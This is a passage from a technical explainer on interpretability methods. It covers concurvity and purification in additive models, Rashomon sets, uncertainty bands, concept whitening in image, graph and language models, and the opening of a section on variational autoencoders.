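Plots of every curve in an additive model describe the model exactly if they are fine enough to show the narrow peaks. But the curves can misrepresent the world even when the model predicts well. In *The Quadrilateral Loss*, Di Cecco (2026) recounts the best-known case. Rich Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on the records of pneumonia patients, and it gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying. Fewer of these patients died because doctors treated them more urgently, not because asthma protected them. The asthma term was correct about the records but would have been dangerous as a guide to who could safely wait for treatment.

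In that case the data at least pointed to one answer. Often they do not, and very different curves fit equally well.

### Correlated features

Suppose the outcome is exactly 3x₁, and the data contain a second feature, x₂, that always equals x₁. The curves

f₁(x₁) = 3x₁ + t·x₁ and f₂(x₂) = −t·x₂

fit perfectly for every value of t. With t = 0, x₂ has no effect. With t = −3, x₂ has the whole effect and x₁ has none. With t = 10, the curves are 13x₁ and −10x₂, and a reader would conclude that x₂ strongly lowers the outcome. The choice also affects predictions as soon as a new case breaks the pattern. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the three models predict 3, 0 and 13.

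Statisticians call this problem *concurvity*. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define perfect concurvity as the existence of functions g₁ to gₚ and a constant c, not all zero, for which

c + g₁(x₁) + … + gₚ(xₚ) = 0

on every row of the data. Adding any multiple of this sum to a model changes its curves but not its predictions on those rows. If the functions are straight lines, this is the familiar problem of multicollinearity in linear regression. Curves make it more common. When x₂ = |x₁| and x₁ is symmetric around zero, the two features have no linear correlation, yet a curve for x₁ can reproduce x₂ exactly. Real features rarely match this well, but if they come close, large cancelling curves cost almost nothing in accuracy.

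Siems and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

λ × the average of |Corr(fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ))| over all pairs of features

The average lies between 0 and 1, and λ sets its weight. The reasoning is that uncorrelated curves cannot cancel each other out, because the variance of their sum equals the sum of their variances. The sum can therefore be constant only if every curve is constant.

In a first test, the outcome depended on x₁ alone. When x₁ and x₂ were independent, NAMs found the right answer with or without the penalty. When the two features were identical, unpenalised networks used both, and penalised networks used one or the other, depending on their random starting weights. When the correlation was 0.9, penalised networks used the correct feature more often than the wrong one. When x₂ = |x₁|, the penalty reduced the correlation between the two curves from 0.92 to −0.03.

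Siems and colleagues then trained NAMs on six real datasets. On California Housing, a moderate penalty cut the average correlation from about 0.2 to 0.05, while the average test error rose from about 0.58 to 0.64. In the 60 networks trained without the penalty, the contributions of population and number of households largely cancelled each other out. In the 60 trained with it, both contributions were small. The curve for median income, which has little correlation with the other features, hardly changed. The importance scores for latitude and longitude fell into two clusters because the penalty encouraged each network to rely more on one of the two, even though house prices clearly depend on both.

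Zero correlation does not guarantee a unique answer either. If x₁ and x₂ are identical and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the curves 1.5x₁ + 2.9x₁² and 1.5x₂ − 2.9x₂² also add up to 3x₁, and their correlation is almost zero. The first curve bends upwards and the second downwards, although the true relationship is a straight line.

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, give an example with less extreme features. The outcome depends directly on three features, one of which is the square of a fourth plus a little noise. A NAM given the correct three had an average error of 0.528. Replacing the noisy square with the fourth feature raised the error to 0.539. That difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, so someone choosing features by accuracy could easily pick the wrong set.

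The data don't determine how to divide an effect among correlated features, so the division depends on the training method. Feature dropout in a NAM spreads the effect over the correlated features, while the concurvity penalty concentrates it on a few. The penalty makes the explanation shorter and more repeatable, but it doesn't show which feature matters in the world.

### Effects that move between curves and heat maps

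Including heat maps for pairs of features makes the curves for single features ambiguous, even when the features are independent. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, in which the curve for x₁ rises. The same function can be written as −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2), in which the curve for x₁ falls. Both versions give the same prediction for every input, so collecting more data cannot help us choose between them.

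The usual remedy is a convention that puts everything a single-feature curve can express into the curve and leaves only the rest in the heat map. Statisticians call the result the functional ANOVA decomposition. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm, called purification, that converts a trained model into this form without changing its predictions.

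An example is the function f = x₁x₂, where the features are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At first the whole function is in the heat map, which contains a 1 where both features are 1 and a 0 in the other three cells.

1. The row for x₁ = 0 averages 0, and the row for x₁ = 1 averages 0.5. Subtract each average from its row and add it to the curve for x₁.
2. The column for x₂ = 0 now averages −0.25, and the column for x₂ = 1 averages 0.25. Move these averages to the curve for x₂.
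3. The curve for x₁, with values 0 and 0.5, averages 0.25. Move that to the constant.

Every row and column of the heat map now averages zero, and so does each curve. If x₂ is 1 nine times in ten, the averages have different weights and the same steps give different curves:

| Term | x₂ is 1 half the time | x₂ is 1 nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Curve for x₁, at 0 and 1 | −0.25, +0.25 | −0.45, +0.45 |
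| Curve for x₂, at 0 and 1 | −0.25, +0.25 | −0.45, +0.05 |
| Heat map where both are 1 | +0.25 | +0.05 |

Both columns add up to 1 when both features are 1, as they should. The function is the same, but the effect of x₁ is nearly twice as large in the second column because x₂ is usually 1. Two hospitals with the same model but different patients would therefore get different purified curves, and each set would be correct for its own patients.

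When features are correlated, the algorithm has to repeat the row and column steps until the averages reach zero. Lengerich and colleagues prove that this happens quickly. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2024) applies purification to boosted trees with up to three features per term. The paper finds that terms with four or more features are difficult and sometimes impossible to purify, because the tables become too large.

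Purification can drastically change the learned effects on real data. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees with pairwise terms on the COMPAS data. Before purification, many of the single-feature effects had the opposite sign to those in other additive models. Afterwards, the models agreed much better. On California Housing, the unpurified heat map for latitude and longitude showed the most expensive real estate in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this error, which came from the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco.

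The effect of purification depends on how the model was trained. EBMs fit the single-feature curves first and add pairs afterwards, so purification has less to move from the pairs into the curves. In an EBM trained on intensive-care records, the curve for age hardly changed, but the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appeared in many pairs, changed significantly. Its shape near a value of 50 also depended on whether the researchers weighted all combinations of values equally or by how often they occurred. The right weights are the true frequencies, which nobody knows exactly.

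Park and colleagues build the convention into the network, so its terms don't need to be purified afterwards. Each unit is a smooth step whose two levels average to zero over the data. A pairwise term multiplies two such units, so each of its rows and columns also averages to zero. The functions their network learned were more stable than those of NAMs on all nine datasets they compared. On California Housing, its stability score (lower is better) was 0.012 without pairwise terms and 0.035 with them, compared with 0.045 and 0.071 for NAMs.

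They also tested whether the models could tell the real terms in three synthetic functions from spurious ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their network scored between 0.94 and 1.00. NAMs with pairs scored between 0.31 and 0.38, which means they tended to rank spurious terms above real ones.

Two more designs use Bayesian methods. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) reports components that are more stable than a NAM's when the training data are randomly resampled. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) reports components that are more stable than those of both NAMs and the network of Park and colleagues.

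The zero-average condition can't explain all of these gains. In a model without pairwise terms, it only fixes a constant for each curve, so the smoother units that Park and colleagues use may account for some of them. The condition also averages over each feature separately, as if the features were independent. It determines how to split up a given function, but when x₁ and x₂ are identical in the data, it can't determine whether that function should be 3x₁ or 13x₁ − 10x₂.

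### Equally accurate models that disagree

Different training algorithms can also learn different curves from the same data. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared nine ways of fitting an additive model on ten classification datasets. The four main methods were EBMs, boosted trees with a single split, splines, and a method that favours flat curves. Their average scores ranged only from 86.4 to 86.6 out of 100.

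On COMPAS, a spline model showed a strong effect of race, while an EBM variant showed almost none and scored slightly higher (74.5 against 74.3). The spline model's predicted risk of reoffending also rose steeply with length of stay, which had no effect under the flat-curve method. Accuracy does not show which of these curves is right.

A standard EBM cycles through the features, but the variant always grows its next tree on whichever feature reduces the error most. It therefore rarely uses a weak feature when stronger, correlated features can reduce the same error, so its flat curve for race doesn't show that race is irrelevant.

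Concentrating on a few features can also hurt small groups, because a feature that matters only to them barely changes the total loss. On the Adult income-prediction dataset, the variant's loss was 5.3% higher than the standard EBM's overall but 19% higher for the 271 people in the smallest racial category. On COMPAS, it was 0.5% higher overall and 6.5% higher for the 31 Asian defendants, but 2.3% lower for the 11 Native American defendants. The Adult result is more convincing because these two COMPAS groups are so small and their results go in opposite directions.

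Chang and colleagues also generated new labels for six of the datasets from additive models with known curves. Each algorithm tended to recover curves of its own type best. Splines, for example, did well when the true curves were smooth and badly when they had steps. The researchers measured robustness by each algorithm's worst result across five kinds of true curve, on a scale from 0 for the worst competitor to 100 for the best. The flat-curve method averaged 54, single-split boosted trees 52, EBMs 38 and splines 35. No algorithm was reliably close to the true curves across all shapes. The study did not include NAMs.

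Different additive models can learn similar curves, though. Di Cecco overlaid the curves of four additive models of California house prices, including neural networks and boosted trees. Their curves largely agreed, even though the trees produce steps and the networks produce smooth curves. On the same dataset, the NAMs that Siems and colleagues trained without a penalty varied much more. How much the curves disagree may therefore depend on the networks' flexibility and tuning, as well as on the data.

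### Mapping the set of good models

One response is to study the whole set of near-optimal models, called the Rashomon set, instead of choosing one. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) approximates this set for additive models whose curves are step functions with few steps.

Once the positions of the steps are fixed, a list of heights, ω, describes the whole model. Zhong and colleagues accept every list whose loss is below a chosen limit, such as 1% above the minimum. Near the minimum, the loss is shaped roughly like a bowl, and a horizontal slice through a bowl is an ellipse. With many heights, the slice becomes an ellipsoid:

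(ω − ω₀)ᵀ Q (ω − ω₀) ≤ 1

Here ω₀ is the centre, and the matrix Q sets how far the ellipsoid extends in each direction. If two features are nearly identical, the ellipsoid is long in the direction that raises one feature's curve and lowers the other's, because that change hardly affects the loss. The first estimate of Q comes from the curvature of the loss at its minimum. An optimiser then enlarges the ellipsoid as much as possible while keeping nearly all of it inside the true set.

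Finding the first ellipsoid takes about 5 to 18 minutes on three of the datasets. Removing a step means setting two neighbouring heights equal, which cuts a flat slice through the ellipsoid. The slice is also an ellipsoid and takes less than a thousandth of a second to compute.

A user can then find the most and the least that any good model relies on a feature. On a diabetes dataset, blood glucose was important even in the good model that relied on it least. This range is more informative than a single importance score because a wide range shows that the score depends on an arbitrary choice among good models.

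The method can also be used to check a suspicious jump. In intensive-care data, one fitted curve for the lung-function measure dropped sharply at about 330. Zhong and colleagues sampled 10,000 models from the ellipsoid, and the curve dropped at that point in 7,012 of them. In some of the others, it jumped upwards. Only about 0.012% of the patients had values within that narrow step, so its height hardly affected the loss.

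The 70% is a share of the ellipsoid's volume, not the probability that the drop is real, and it depends on the loss limit, the penalties and the choice of steps. The set contains only additive step functions, so it can't show what a model with interactions would have learned.

### Error bands and constraints

Most users will want something simpler, such as an error band around each curve. The spread across an ensemble of networks provides one with little extra effort, but it can understate the range of good models. Zhong and colleagues repeatedly refitted models to random samples of the data, and the results were often too similar to show the full extent of the Rashomon set. Averaging can also hide disagreement between networks. If half of them attribute an effect to latitude and half attribute it to longitude, the average gives each feature half the effect, which none of the networks learned.

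Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles*, compute an uncertainty band around each curve from a single trained model. They use the Laplace approximation, which treats the loss around the trained weights as bowl-shaped. The more slowly the loss rises as a weight moves away from its trained value, the wider the range of plausible values for that weight. The method converts this uncertainty about the weights into the bands, which are wider where there are few patients.

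Training also sets how strongly each feature's network is held near zero, which effectively switches off features that add nothing. The Bayesian version scored 79.6 at predicting deaths in intensive care on MIMIC-III, compared with 77.6 for an ordinary NAM, and its curves were smoother.

These bands leave out much of the uncertainty due to correlated features. To keep the computation manageable, Bouchiat and colleagues ignore the covariance between the networks of different features. The band for one curve therefore doesn't reflect how far that curve could shift if another curve shifted to compensate.

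Suppose two identical features have one weight each. The prior has a precision (1 divided by the variance) of 1 for each weight, and the data have a precision of 100 for their sum. The correct standard deviation of each weight is then 0.71. Leaving out the covariance gives 0.10, which makes the band seven times too narrow.

Switching off features can mislead in a similar way. The Bayesian NAM dropped a patient's bicarbonate level because another blood measurement, the anion gap, depends on it linearly and carried the same information about risk. The flat bicarbonate curve means that bicarbonate adds nothing once the model has the anion gap, but a doctor could easily misread it as evidence that bicarbonate has no bearing on survival.

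*Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) combines the two approaches by computing a Laplace band for each network in an ensemble and widening the result by the variation between the networks. This should recover some of the missing uncertainty if the networks converge to different solutions.

Users can also narrow the choice with their own knowledge, most simply by requiring a curve to be monotonic (only rising or only falling). Yang and colleagues give the example that a credit score should never fall as income rises. Boosted trees can enforce this by rejecting any split that breaks the rule. Zhong and colleagues instead look for a monotonic curve among the good models they have already found. For blood pressure in the diabetes data, this took 0.04 seconds and removed an implausible jump at about 60. The search has the advantage of showing whether any good model fits the user's belief.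 If none does, either the belief or the data should be rechecked.

A constraint can also hide a problem. If someone had forced the model's predicted risk of death to rise with asthma, the plot would have looked sensible. But the model could still have picked up the effect of the extra care through other features that correlate with asthma, where a doctor would be less likely to notice it.

### Causes missing from the data

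No penalty, error band or set of good models can correct for a cause that nobody recorded. If the records don't include how urgently doctors treated each patient, every accurate additive model may give asthma a protective effect. Collecting more records of the same kind would narrow the error band around that effect without correcting it.

Unrecorded treatment might also explain some of the sharp changes in medical curves. Chang and colleagues found that an EBM's risk curve for systolic blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225. They suggest that doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds, which lowers the patients' risk. This is plausible, but in the experiment with known curves, tree-based models also learned a drop at 175 and a jump at 225 when the true curve was smooth. Some of the dips may therefore come from the algorithm. Distinguishing the two explanations would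 require data on which patients received the extra treatment.

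## How does concept whitening tie a network's internal axes to chosen concepts?

Additive models are of little use on raw pixels, but concept whitening can be applied at a hidden layer of an image classifier. The user picks a few concepts, such as "airplane" and "bed", and supplies example pictures of each. The layer then gives each concept its own axis. Chen and colleagues use the concept whitening layer in place of batch normalization, a standard layer that gives each unit's activations zero mean and unit variance.

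### Why concept directions can mislead

Post hoc methods often represent a concept as a direction in latent space, such as the one from the origin towards the concept's examples. The cosine between two directions measures how similar the concepts are, and it is 0 when the directions are at right angles. Chen and colleagues describe two situations in which unrelated concepts appear similar by this measure.

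A layer's activations may not be centred on zero. Suppose a layer has two units, and their average activations are (10, 11) for airplanes and (11, 10) for beds. Both averages lie far from the origin in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.995 between them. If the average over all pictures is (10.5, 10.5), subtracting it gives (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which point in opposite directions.

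The activations may also form a stretched cloud. Suppose each unit has zero mean and unit variance, as after batch normalization, but the two units have a correlation of 0.8. Most of the variation then runs along one diagonal. If airplanes average (1, 0.5) and beds (0.5, 1), the cosine similarity between these averages is 0.8, mainly because of the layer's general variation along that diagonal.

### Centre, whiten, rotate

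The module transforms an activation vector z in three steps:

1. It subtracts the average activation μ.
2. It multiplies the result by a whitening matrix W, which satisfies WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Every direction now has a variance of 1, and no two axes correlate.
3. It multiplies by Qᵀ, where Q is an orthogonal matrix, meaning that its columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. This turns the space without stretching it.

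The output is QᵀW(z − μ). In the stretched example, one valid choice of W turns (z₁, z₂) into (1.49z₁ − 0.745z₂, 1.49z₂ − 0.745z₁). Airplanes move from (1, 0.5) to (1.12, 0) and beds from (0.5, 1) to (0, 1.12). The cosine between the two vectors falls from 0.8 to 0.

The third step is possible because whitening doesn't have a unique answer. As *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) notes, infinitely many matrices whiten the same data. White data have the identity matrix I as their covariance, and turning them changes this to QᵀIQ = QᵀQ = I, which is the same thing. A white cloud is equally wide in every direction, so it stays white however it is turned. Concept whitening uses this freedom to choose the turn that best matches the concepts:

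maximise q₁·m₁ + … + qₖ·mₖ, subject to QᵀQ = I

Here mⱼ is the average whitened activation of concept j's examples, and qⱼ is column j of Q, the axis for that concept. The sum grows as each concept's examples score higher on their own axis. It doesn't penalize high scores on other axes, so those scores are kept down only because the axes are at right angles and the whitened activations average zero.

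### Two concepts that point the same way

Whitening does not always separate concepts as neatly as it did airplanes and beds. Suppose the whitened averages are (0.6, 0.8) for "airplane" and (0.8, 0.6) for "sky". They are only 16 degrees apart, but their axes have to be 90 degrees apart. The best choice is (0, 1) for airplane and (1, 0) for sky:

| | Score on airplane axis | Score on sky axis |
|---|---|---|
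| Airplane pictures | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Sky pictures | 0.6 | 0.8 |

If airplanes were the only concept, their axis could point at their average and give them a score of 1. When sky also has an axis, airplanes score only 0.8 on theirs, and sky pictures score 0.6 on that same axis. A larger layer would not improve this, because the two averages lie in one plane and tilting an axis out of that plane only lowers the scores.

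The best choice here swaps the two original axes, which is a reflection, not a rotation. Training turns the axes gradually, so it can't produce a reflection. The best rotation gives each concept 0.6 on its own axis and 0.8 on the other's, so each axis would respond more strongly to the wrong concept. This should do no harm in a real layer, because training can combine the swap with a flip of an axis that isn't assigned a concept.

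### How training alternates

Training alternates between two tasks. For 20 batches of ordinary training images, Q stays fixed while gradient descent adjusts the rest of the network to classify the images and running averages update μ and W. Then the concept examples go through the network, and a single step adjusts Q while everything else stays fixed.

An ordinary gradient step would leave the columns of Q slightly off from right angles. Chen and colleagues instead use a formula called the Cayley transform:

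new Q = (I + (η/2)A)⁻¹(I − (η/2)A)Q, where A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ

G is the gradient of the alignment loss and η is the step size. In two dimensions the formula gives a rotation by a small angle, and in any number of dimensions Q remains exactly orthogonal.

Chen and colleagues describe this kind of optimisation as NP-hard in general, but when the activations are fixed and each example has one vector, a standard matrix factorisation gives the best Q directly. Gradual steps still make sense because the activations keep changing during training, and because scoring an image involves a pooling step that the direct solution does not cover. Each unit of an image network produces a map of activations, one per position in the picture. Whitening treats every position as a separate example, and the picture's score is the average of the largest values from each small patch of the map.

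The concept examples influence only Q, so they don't train the earlier layers to detect airplanes. If a layer contains no information about airplanes, rotating its axes can't add any, and the airplane axis shows the closest substitute in the layer.

The whitening is also approximate, because computing W exactly takes a lot of computation. Joseph, Kiem and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds*, describe the usual shortcut, which improves an estimate of W by repeated matrix multiplication. Every direction should end up with a variance of 1, but those with the most variance converge first. After five rounds, a direction that held 10% of the total variance reaches 0.995, while one that held 0.1% reaches only 0.056. In a layer with 512 units, the average direction holds 0.2%. Chen and colleagues found correlations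 close to zero in every layer they checked, so the approximation seems adequate for their networks.

### Accuracy and alignment in the 2020 experiments

Chen and colleagues took four networks already trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and airfields. In each network, they replaced one batch normalization layer with concept whitening and trained for one more pass through the data. The concept examples were objects cropped from MS COCO, a dataset with 80 kinds of labelled object, and each run used three of these kinds as its concepts.

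| Network | Original accuracy | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

The choice of layer made little difference, and going from three concepts to nine lowered ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point. The module loses no information, because the next layer could in principle undo the whitening and the rotation. That probably explains why accuracy holds up, but it also means that high accuracy is not evidence that the axes are readable.

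To measure how well the layer separates concepts, Chen and colleagues divided the average cosine similarity between activations for pictures of different concepts by the average for pictures of the same concept. For seven concepts in a late layer of ResNet18, the ratio was 0.94 in the standard network and 0.35 with concept whitening. Some of this improvement is expected because whitening shrinks the directions that all pictures share. A third network, which had no whitening but had an extra loss that trained one unit to recognise each concept, had a ratio of 0.85. A network can therefore learn to tell concepts apart while its activations for them still point in similar directions.

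The next test checked whether pictures of a concept score higher on its axis than pictures of the other 79 concepts. AUC, also called AUROC, is the probability that a random picture of the concept scores higher than a random picture of another concept.

| Concept | AUC in layer 2 | AUC in layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.818 | 0.993 |
| Bed | 0.692 | 0.906 |
| Person | 0.757 | 0.966 |

Across 14 concepts and eight layers, the axes generally did better than the best single unit of an ordinary network and two post hoc methods, TCAV and IBD, which find a concept's direction by training a linear classifier on the activations.

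Chen and colleagues call this AUC "concept purity", but it doesn't test whether each axis carries information about its own concept alone. An airplane axis could rank airplanes perfectly and still indicate whether a picture contains sky, and other axes could carry information about airplanes. A stricter measure, the oracle impurity score, compares how well a unit predicts other concepts with how well the true labels for its own concept predict them.

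The low scores in layer 2 are consistent with the pictures that rank highest on each axis there. Those on the airplane axis show white or grey objects against blue backgrounds, and those on the bed axis have warm colours. A photograph of a blue bed ranks higher on the airplane axis than on the bed axis in early layers, but lower in later ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the module discovers simpler concepts that the network uses to form complex ones.

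This interpretation needs some caution, because what an early axis seems to detect depends on how the activation map is reduced to a single score. The top pictures for "person" in layer 2 had dark backgrounds with vertical lights under the patch-based score, but dense textures under a plain average over the map.

### Which axes the classifier uses

An axis can match a concept perfectly even if the later layers don't use it. To measure an axis's importance to the classifier, Chen and colleagues shuffled its values among the test pictures and divided the resulting loss by the original loss. If shuffling raises the loss from 0.50 to 0.60, the importance is 1.2. A value of 1 means that the classifier doesn't depend on the axis. Shuffling the airplane axis raised the loss for recognising airfields much more than shuffling unrelated axes did, but made almost no difference for bedrooms.

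They also tried the method on 9,058 images of skin lesions, to predict which were malignant. They chose "patient under 20" and "lesion at least 10 mm across" as the concepts because the dataset recorded both. Balanced accuracy, which gives the benign and malignant classes equal weight, was 72.26% with concept whitening and 71.65% without it.

The age axis had an importance of about 1, so the classifier did not rely on it. The size axis was more important than roughly three-quarters of the 512 axes in the layer. The most important axis had no assigned concept. In the pictures that activated it most, the decisive regions tended to lie along the edge of the lesion, and doctors use irregular borders to detect melanoma. The dataset has no labels for borders, so a doctor would have to add them before anyone could give the concept its own axis.

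That is a useful lead for researchers, but it also shows that two named axes can explain little of the classifier. The alignment objective only requires the unnamed axes to be at right angles to the other axes, so another training run might spread the information about borders across several of them.

### What uncorrelated axes can still share

Whitening makes the axes uncorrelated, but not necessarily independent. An axis that tracks the absolute value of the airplane score can be uncorrelated with the airplane axis, just as |x₁| was with x₁. A later layer can still use that axis, so deleting the airplane axis would not guarantee that the network had stopped using information about airplanes.

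Named axes also make up a small part of a layer. Whitening gives every axis the same variance, so seven concepts among 512 axes account for 1.4% of the variation. The user could name more axes, up to the number of units, but each concept needs its own set of examples. Even if every axis were named, the layers after the module would still be an ordinary network that combines the concepts in ways nobody can interpret.

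*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) divides a layer into concept units and residual units, which carry everything else, and whitens them together so that the residual units do not repeat the concepts. The method therefore needs no separate step to optimise Q. The designer can stop the whitening after as few as two rounds to leave some correlation between units. Even full whitening would remove only linear overlap between the two groups.

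The choice of concepts can also affect accuracy. In *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021) trained a network to predict which room or victim a player would go to next in a simulated rescue mission. The concepts were the time on the mission clock, what the player could see, and what the player knew about the rules and signals.

| Concepts used | Accuracy, trained from scratch | Accuracy, starting from a trained network |
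|---|---|---|
| None (no whitening) | 73.0% | – |
| View only (3 concepts) | 41.2% | 54.9% |
| View and clock (7) | 69.2% | 77.9% |
| View, clock and knowledge (10) | 84.0% | 84.1% |

Oguntola and colleagues conclude that a good choice of concepts matters for performance. The size of the effect is puzzling, though, because rotating the axes does not remove information from a layer. The dataset had only 75 recorded missions, a fifth of them used for testing, so some of the variation in performance may come from unstable training. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that concept whitening always preserves accuracy, particularly when a network is trained from scratch on little data.

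### Concepts that belong together

Airplanes and sky often appear in the same photographs, so forcing their axes to be uncorrelated may distort both. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and propose relaxing the condition in future work. The designer would group concepts into broad topics, keep different topics uncorrelated, and allow correlation within each topic. The covariance matrix would then consist of square blocks along the diagonal instead of being the identity.

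Under the relaxed version, if airplane and sky in the two-dimensional example belonged to the same topic, each axis could point straight at its own concept's average. Airplanes would score 1 on the airplane axis instead of 0.8, and sky pictures would score 0.96 on it instead of 0.6. The axes would fit their concepts better, but a high airplane score would be weaker evidence of an airplane.

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification*, keep the right angles and build the relationships into the objective. They arrange 21 classes of farm objects in a tree, with Fuji and Melrose under "apple", for example. A concept's examples should score high on its own axis and also on the axes of its children:

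maximise the sum over concepts i of [qᵢ·mᵢ + the average of q_c·mᵢ over the children c of i]

A separate loss keeps pictures of sibling classes a minimum distance apart, but closer to each other than to pictures of "cousin" classes elsewhere in the tree. The axes are therefore no longer meant to give each concept a single coordinate. If the average for "apple" has length 1 and equal coordinates on its own axis and those of three varieties, each coordinate can be at most 0.5, because the squares of the four can't add up to more than 1.

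With ordinary concept whitening, nearly all the pictures clustered in one corner of a plot of the Fuji and Melrose axes. In an early layer, the five pictures that scored highest for Melrose apples were all of weeds. The hierarchical version separated the varieties and placed them near other fruit. This evidence comes mainly from plots and selected pictures, and does not include a measure of how much each axis reveals about other concepts. The hierarchical version's accuracy was 69.5%, compared with 69.3% for ordinary concept whitening, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. Dai and colleagues did not report the accuracy of a network without whitening.

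### Molecules and crystals

Concept whitening also works on data other than images. Two research groups have applied it to graph neural networks, which represent a molecule or crystal as atoms joined by links. La Rosa (2024), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, uses molecular properties as concepts, so a molecule is an example of a concept if, say, its weight is above a threshold. On BACE, one of four drug-design datasets, concept whitening raised the AUC of three kinds of graph network from 0.86–0.87 to 0.91–0.93.

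The gain may have little to do with whitening itself. The whitened networks received up to 50 further passes through the data (the image networks had needed one), and the examples used to align them also gave them information about chemical properties.

La Rosa checked the axis for the number of heteroatoms (atoms other than carbon and hydrogen) by tracing it back to the input. The most influential atoms were oxygen and nitrogen, both heteroatoms, which is convincing evidence that the axis represents its concept.

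The results for related properties are harder to interpret. Polar surface area and solubility in fat remained similar after whitening, with a score of 0.68, which La Rosa considers reasonable because they are chemically related. The similarity between polar surface area and the number of nitrogen and oxygen atoms fell from 0.37 to 0.2, which he presents as a good separation of unlike properties. But a molecule's polar surface comes largely from its nitrogen and oxygen atoms, so the layer may have separated two related properties.

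Joseph and colleagues used a larger dataset of 33,520 simulated crystals from a family called delafossites. The network had to identify which of three stacking patterns each crystal's atomic layers followed, and the concepts were three angles between atoms. It reached 84.94% with concept whitening and 85.58% with batch normalization.

They report that the whitened network was more robust to noisy concepts and small training sets. With half the data, for example, it scored about 84%, against 79% for the network with batch normalization. But the network with batch normalization scored 82% with only 1% of the data, so its lower score at 50% looks more like variation between runs than an effect of dataset size.

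In a harder task, the network predicted whether a crystal was non-magnetic, ferromagnetic or antiferromagnetic, using nine physical quantities as concepts. It was right 82.6% of the time. Between 73% and 91% of the crystals were non-magnetic, depending on the stacking, so always answering "non-magnetic" would also have scored well.

Alignment with the nine concepts was only moderate. Joseph and colleagues measured it by the R² between a concept and an axis. R² was about 0.6 for the numbers of certain electrons, with signs of overfitting, and 0.4 to 0.5 for the best-aligned measures of magnetic coupling. In the stacking experiments, they measured how strongly any axis correlated with the concept, so a high value does not show that the intended axis represents the concept.

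### Transformers and large language models

Concept whitening has seen little use in transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. Joseph and colleagues noted in 2025 that it had seen limited use outside image recognition. The networks in the published tests are small by current standards, and there is no well-known example of a large language model trained with a concept whitening layer.

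Using concept whitening in large transformers poses practical problems. The Cayley step inverts a matrix with as many rows as the layer has units, so the computation grows roughly with the cube of the layer's width. Going from 512 units to 4,096, a common width for a language model with seven or eight billion parameters, takes about 512 times as much computation. Transformers also generally use layer normalization, which rescales each example separately, instead of batch normalization. When La Rosa replaced layer normalization with concept whitening in graph networks, the AUC stayed the same on one dataset, rose from 0.71 to 0.81 on another, and fell on the other two, in one case from 0.83 to 0.71.

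The most direct attempt with language models applies the idea after training, without changing the model itself. Belo, Soares and Guimaraes (2025), in *Keep CALM and Avoid Harmful Content*, computed whitening and rotation matrices for the last layer of versions of Llama 3, Phi-3 and Gemma 2 with about two to nine billion parameters. As the model generates text, their method transforms each activation, sets the axes associated with harmful answers to zero, and transforms the result back.

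The modified models gave less harmful answers than the originals in 23 of 32 comparisons. They did better than an earlier method that removes directions without whitening in only 17 of 32, so whitening added little by this measure. Results were mixed for Gemma, and preliminary tests on other models were unstable. Belo and colleagues suspect that they had too few examples to estimate the whitening matrix well.

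The axes were also less readable than those in the image experiments. The user did not choose a concept for each one. An algorithm found the main directions of variation among harmful and harmless answers, and the researchers then labelled each axis by reading the ten answers that matched it best. One axis had one kind of crime at its positive end and a different kind at its negative end. Chen and colleagues' objective allows the same problem, because it rewards high scores for a concept's examples but does not determine what lies at the other end of the axis.

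In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) studied a related use of whitening. They tested in 17 language models whether it makes a concept's direction easier to transfer from one language to another, such as from Spanish to German. Whitening beat plain alignment in 50.3% of cases, and a sham version that rescaled by the same amounts along random directions did so in 51.0%. The particular directions that whitening picks out therefore gave no measurable benefit for this task.

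They also found that in 13 of the 17 models, the vocabulary vectors tend to vary less along the directions of word-level concepts than along random directions. This finding is about vocabulary vectors, not a layer's activations, so it does not transfer directly to concept whitening. If activations behave the same way, whitening would amplify the directions that hold these concepts, but the approximate method would whiten those directions last.

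## How do beta-VAE and later objectives try to separate the factors behind the data?

Concept whitening needs examples of each concept, but disentanglement objectives start from unlabelled data, usually images. After training, a person works out what a coordinate means by changing it and seeing how the generated image changes. Most of these objectives modify the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013.

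### The variational autoencoder

The encoder of an ordinary autoencoder outputs one number for each coordinate of the code. The encoder of a VAE outputs two, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The coordinate's value is then a random draw:

z = μ + σε

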